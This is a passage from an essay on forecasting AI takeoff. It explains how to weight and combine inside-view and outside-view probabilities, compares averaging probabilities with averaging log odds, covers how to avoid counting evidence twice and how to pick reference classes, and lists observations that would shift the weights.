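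The rule can also raise the estimate. A rise in pace had a probability of 0.7 on the inside view and 0.4 on the outside view. If it had happened, the inside view's weight would have risen to about 0.64 and the average to about 0.42. A forecaster who would lower the estimate after a quiet year must also be willing to raise it after a fast one. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace roughly doubled is evidence for raising it, though it comes from a single company.

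### Averaging probabilities or log odds

There is another common way to average. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 0.6 becomes 1.5 and 0.1 becomes 1/9. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that averaging the logarithms of the odds is the same as taking their geometric mean:

√(1.5 × 1/9) ≈ 0.41

Odds of 0.41 are a probability of about 0.29, while averaging the probabilities gives 0.35. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets the method that gave the 0.41 as averaging the experts' evidence.

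The choice between averaging probabilities and averaging log odds matters little here. Moving the inside view's weight from 0.5 to 0.4 would lower the ordinary average to 0.30, almost as much as switching to log odds would, and nobody knows the right weight that precisely. The choice matters a great deal when one view gives a probability near zero. If the outside view said 0.001 instead of 0.1, averaging probabilities would give 0.30 and averaging log odds would give about 0.04. A forecaster who averages log odds therefore has to be sure that any tiny probability is justified, and a growth record with three speed-ups could hardly justify one in a thousand.

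The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for averaging the probabilities themselves when one of several models is roughly right and we don't know which. Its opening example combines 1% and 10%, which gives 5.5%, compared with 3.2% from averaging log odds. The two starting figures happen to be close to the chances of a single, suddenly dominant AI that Hanson gave, and Yudkowsky supposedly gave, in 2008.

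Averaging log odds can also give inconsistent answers when there are more than two outcomes. The post imagines three experts and three possible outcomes, one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the others. Averaging the log odds gives each outcome 32.5%, which adds up to less than 100%. Rescaling fixes the total but causes another problem, which Elkin and Pettigrew illustrate with rain. Two forecasters agree that there is a 50% chance of a dry day but disagree about whether any rain would be heavy or light. Their pooled chance of a dry day comes out slightly above 50%. Similarly, two people who agreed on a 50% chance of a gradual takeoff could end up with a different figure just because they disagreed about who would lead a sudden one.

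Commenters on the post defended log odds. One built a simulation in which experts saw the same process at different times, and averaging log odds did better across a wide range of settings. The commenter also cited results from Metaculus, a forecasting site, where log odds and medians have beaten averages of probabilities on single yes-or-no questions. These results are a good reason to use log odds when combining many people's judgements. But the inside and outside views of takeoff are more like rival models of what drives research, so averaging probabilities seems the better default.

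### What the average leaves out

A forecast of 0.35 could come from two views that both give 0.35, or from one that gives 0.6 and one that gives 0.1. The weights matter only if the views disagree. In that case, the forecast could also move a long way within a year, and it is worth the effort to find out which view is right.

The average may also describe a future that neither view predicts. Suppose the inside view predicts that research will become five times as fast and the outside view predicts no change. The average is three times as fast. An inspection agency built for that pace would be too slow if the inside view were right and unnecessarily expensive if the outside view were. Planners would do better to consider each scenario separately and look for preparations that would be useful in both.

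Elkin and Pettigrew describe an alternative: reporting a range of probabilities, in this case 0.1 to 0.6. The range keeps the disagreement visible but doesn't show how much weight the forecaster gives to each end. It is clearer to report the combined probability of 0.35 along with the 0.6 from the inside view, the 0.1 from the outside view, and the equal weights used to combine them.

Both views could also be partly wrong. A commenter on *Model Combination and Adjustment* describes tests in which the standard method of reweighting models did worse than cruder ones. That method assumes that exactly one model is right, so as data come in, nearly all the weight goes to whichever is least wrong. Mixtures of the models did better. In a takeoff, AI might speed up software development enormously while new data centres take as long to build as ever. A forecaster should include such a mixed scenario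 from the start, because reweighting can't add a scenario that isn't on the list.

### Evidence that counts twice

People who use both views can easily count the same evidence twice. For example, an outside view can extend the trend in METR's time horizons, but Tadepalli also used those time horizons to estimate returns to research in his causal model. If both methods point to rapid progress, part of that agreement comes from a single set of measurements.

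*Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example of how large the error can be. Two experts start at 50%, collect independent evidence, and each lower their estimate to 25%. Each expert's evidence favours "no" by three to one, so together it favours "no" by nine to one. The right combined probability is therefore 10%, lower than either expert's own. If both had read the same report instead, the combined probability would still be 25%.

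The best way to combine forecasts depends partly on whether the forecasters' information is shared or private, as Dietrich and List argue in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows that when forecasters know different things, pushing their pooled forecast slightly further from 50% is more likely to improve it than to make it worse. According to *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017), the push should get smaller as they share more information, and sometimes it should be toward 50% instead. People who argue about takeoff have mostly read the same essays and looked at the same charts, so their agreement isn't a good reason to become more confident than any of them.

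A practical check is to list the evidence behind each view, remove any shared evidence from one list, and see how much the forecast based on that list changes.

### Choosing a class or a story to fit

Anyone who picks a reference class after seeing what it predicts can choose the one that gives the answer they want. In the worked example, a forecaster who hoped for a fast takeoff could have dropped the research tools and raised the outside-view estimate from 0.1 to 0.2. Choosing the classes first makes this harder, but people can still honestly disagree about how broad a class should be. If the answer depends heavily on the choice of class, the forecaster should be less confident.

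Muehlhauser also proposes saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that there are others. Using several reference classes addresses one of Yudkowsky's complaints, that people who rely on a single class often give answers more specific than anyone's knowledge allows.

Causal reasoning has a similar weakness, because a detailed story can seem more probable than a vague one. "Research doubles in speed because AI learns to choose better experiments" can't be more probable than "research doubles in speed", since the second includes every case of the first. Yet the longer version is easier to believe because its parts fit together. Kahneman and Tversky found something like this when they asked people to predict a student's class standing. People made much the same prediction from a single B as from an A and a C, but were much more confident about the single B, which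 gave them less information but was consistent.

Detailed scenarios are still useful for finding steps that might fail. Writing a rival scenario in equal detail helps in judging how probable the original is. For example, the rival might have AI doing most of the research while a lack of chips keeps progress from speeding up. If the rival is just as convincing, the detail in the original was not evidence for it.

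### One weight for every question

How much weight each view deserves depends on the question. Trends deserve a good deal of weight in forecasting when AI will be able to do most research tasks, because there are years of measurements of AI itself. There are no such measurements of how the pace of research will change after that, so a causal model with measured inputs deserves more weight there. Whether one company gets far ahead depends on how easily discoveries leak, and the history of other industries is relevant to that even if the pace of research is unprecedented.

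A successful forecast on one question shouldn't raise a view's weight on all the others. For example, Yudkowsky's better forecast of the mathematics olympiad should add more weight to his view of when AI capabilities will arrive than to his view of the shape of takeoff.

### Observations that would change the weights

An observation should move the weights according to the ratio of its probabilities under the two views. Suppose the views start with equal weights, and a smooth year of benchmark results has a probability of 0.8 on the inside view and 0.9 on the outside view. Such a year lowers the inside view's weight only to 0.47. An observation with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.04 would instead raise it to 0.91. These figures are also invented, but some possible observations should have ratios of roughly that size.

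In the table, the inside view is that AI research will produce strong feedback and one project will get far ahead. The outside view is that AI will develop and spread as earlier technologies did.

| Question | Observation | Much more likely on |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | With a nearly fixed stock of chips, several doublings of software efficiency in a row each take less time than the last | Inside view |
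| Speed | AI does most of the research for two or three years and the pace hardly changes | Outside view |
| Continuity | A valuable ability jumps more than ten years ahead of its trend in a field with heavy investment | Inside view |
| Locality | One company's lead keeps growing although its rivals have similar chips | Inside view |
| Locality | Rivals match each major advance within months, even when its inventor keeps the method secret | Outside view |

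The conditions matter as much as the results. If a company doubles both its software efficiency and its number of chips, an observer can't easily tell whether AI researchers or extra experiments caused the improvement. A chip shortage that lasted a year or two would make it much easier to tell. A growing lead would also mean little if the leader had simply bought more hardware than anyone else.

Some of these observations require data that only AI companies have, including how they divide their chips between experiments and training and how much of the research AI does. Outsiders can see new models, prices and revenue, but these are much easier to reconcile with either view. Several doublings, each shorter than the last, would be visible only after takeoff was well under way. People who have to prepare before then will probably still give the two views weights close to the ones they started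 with.
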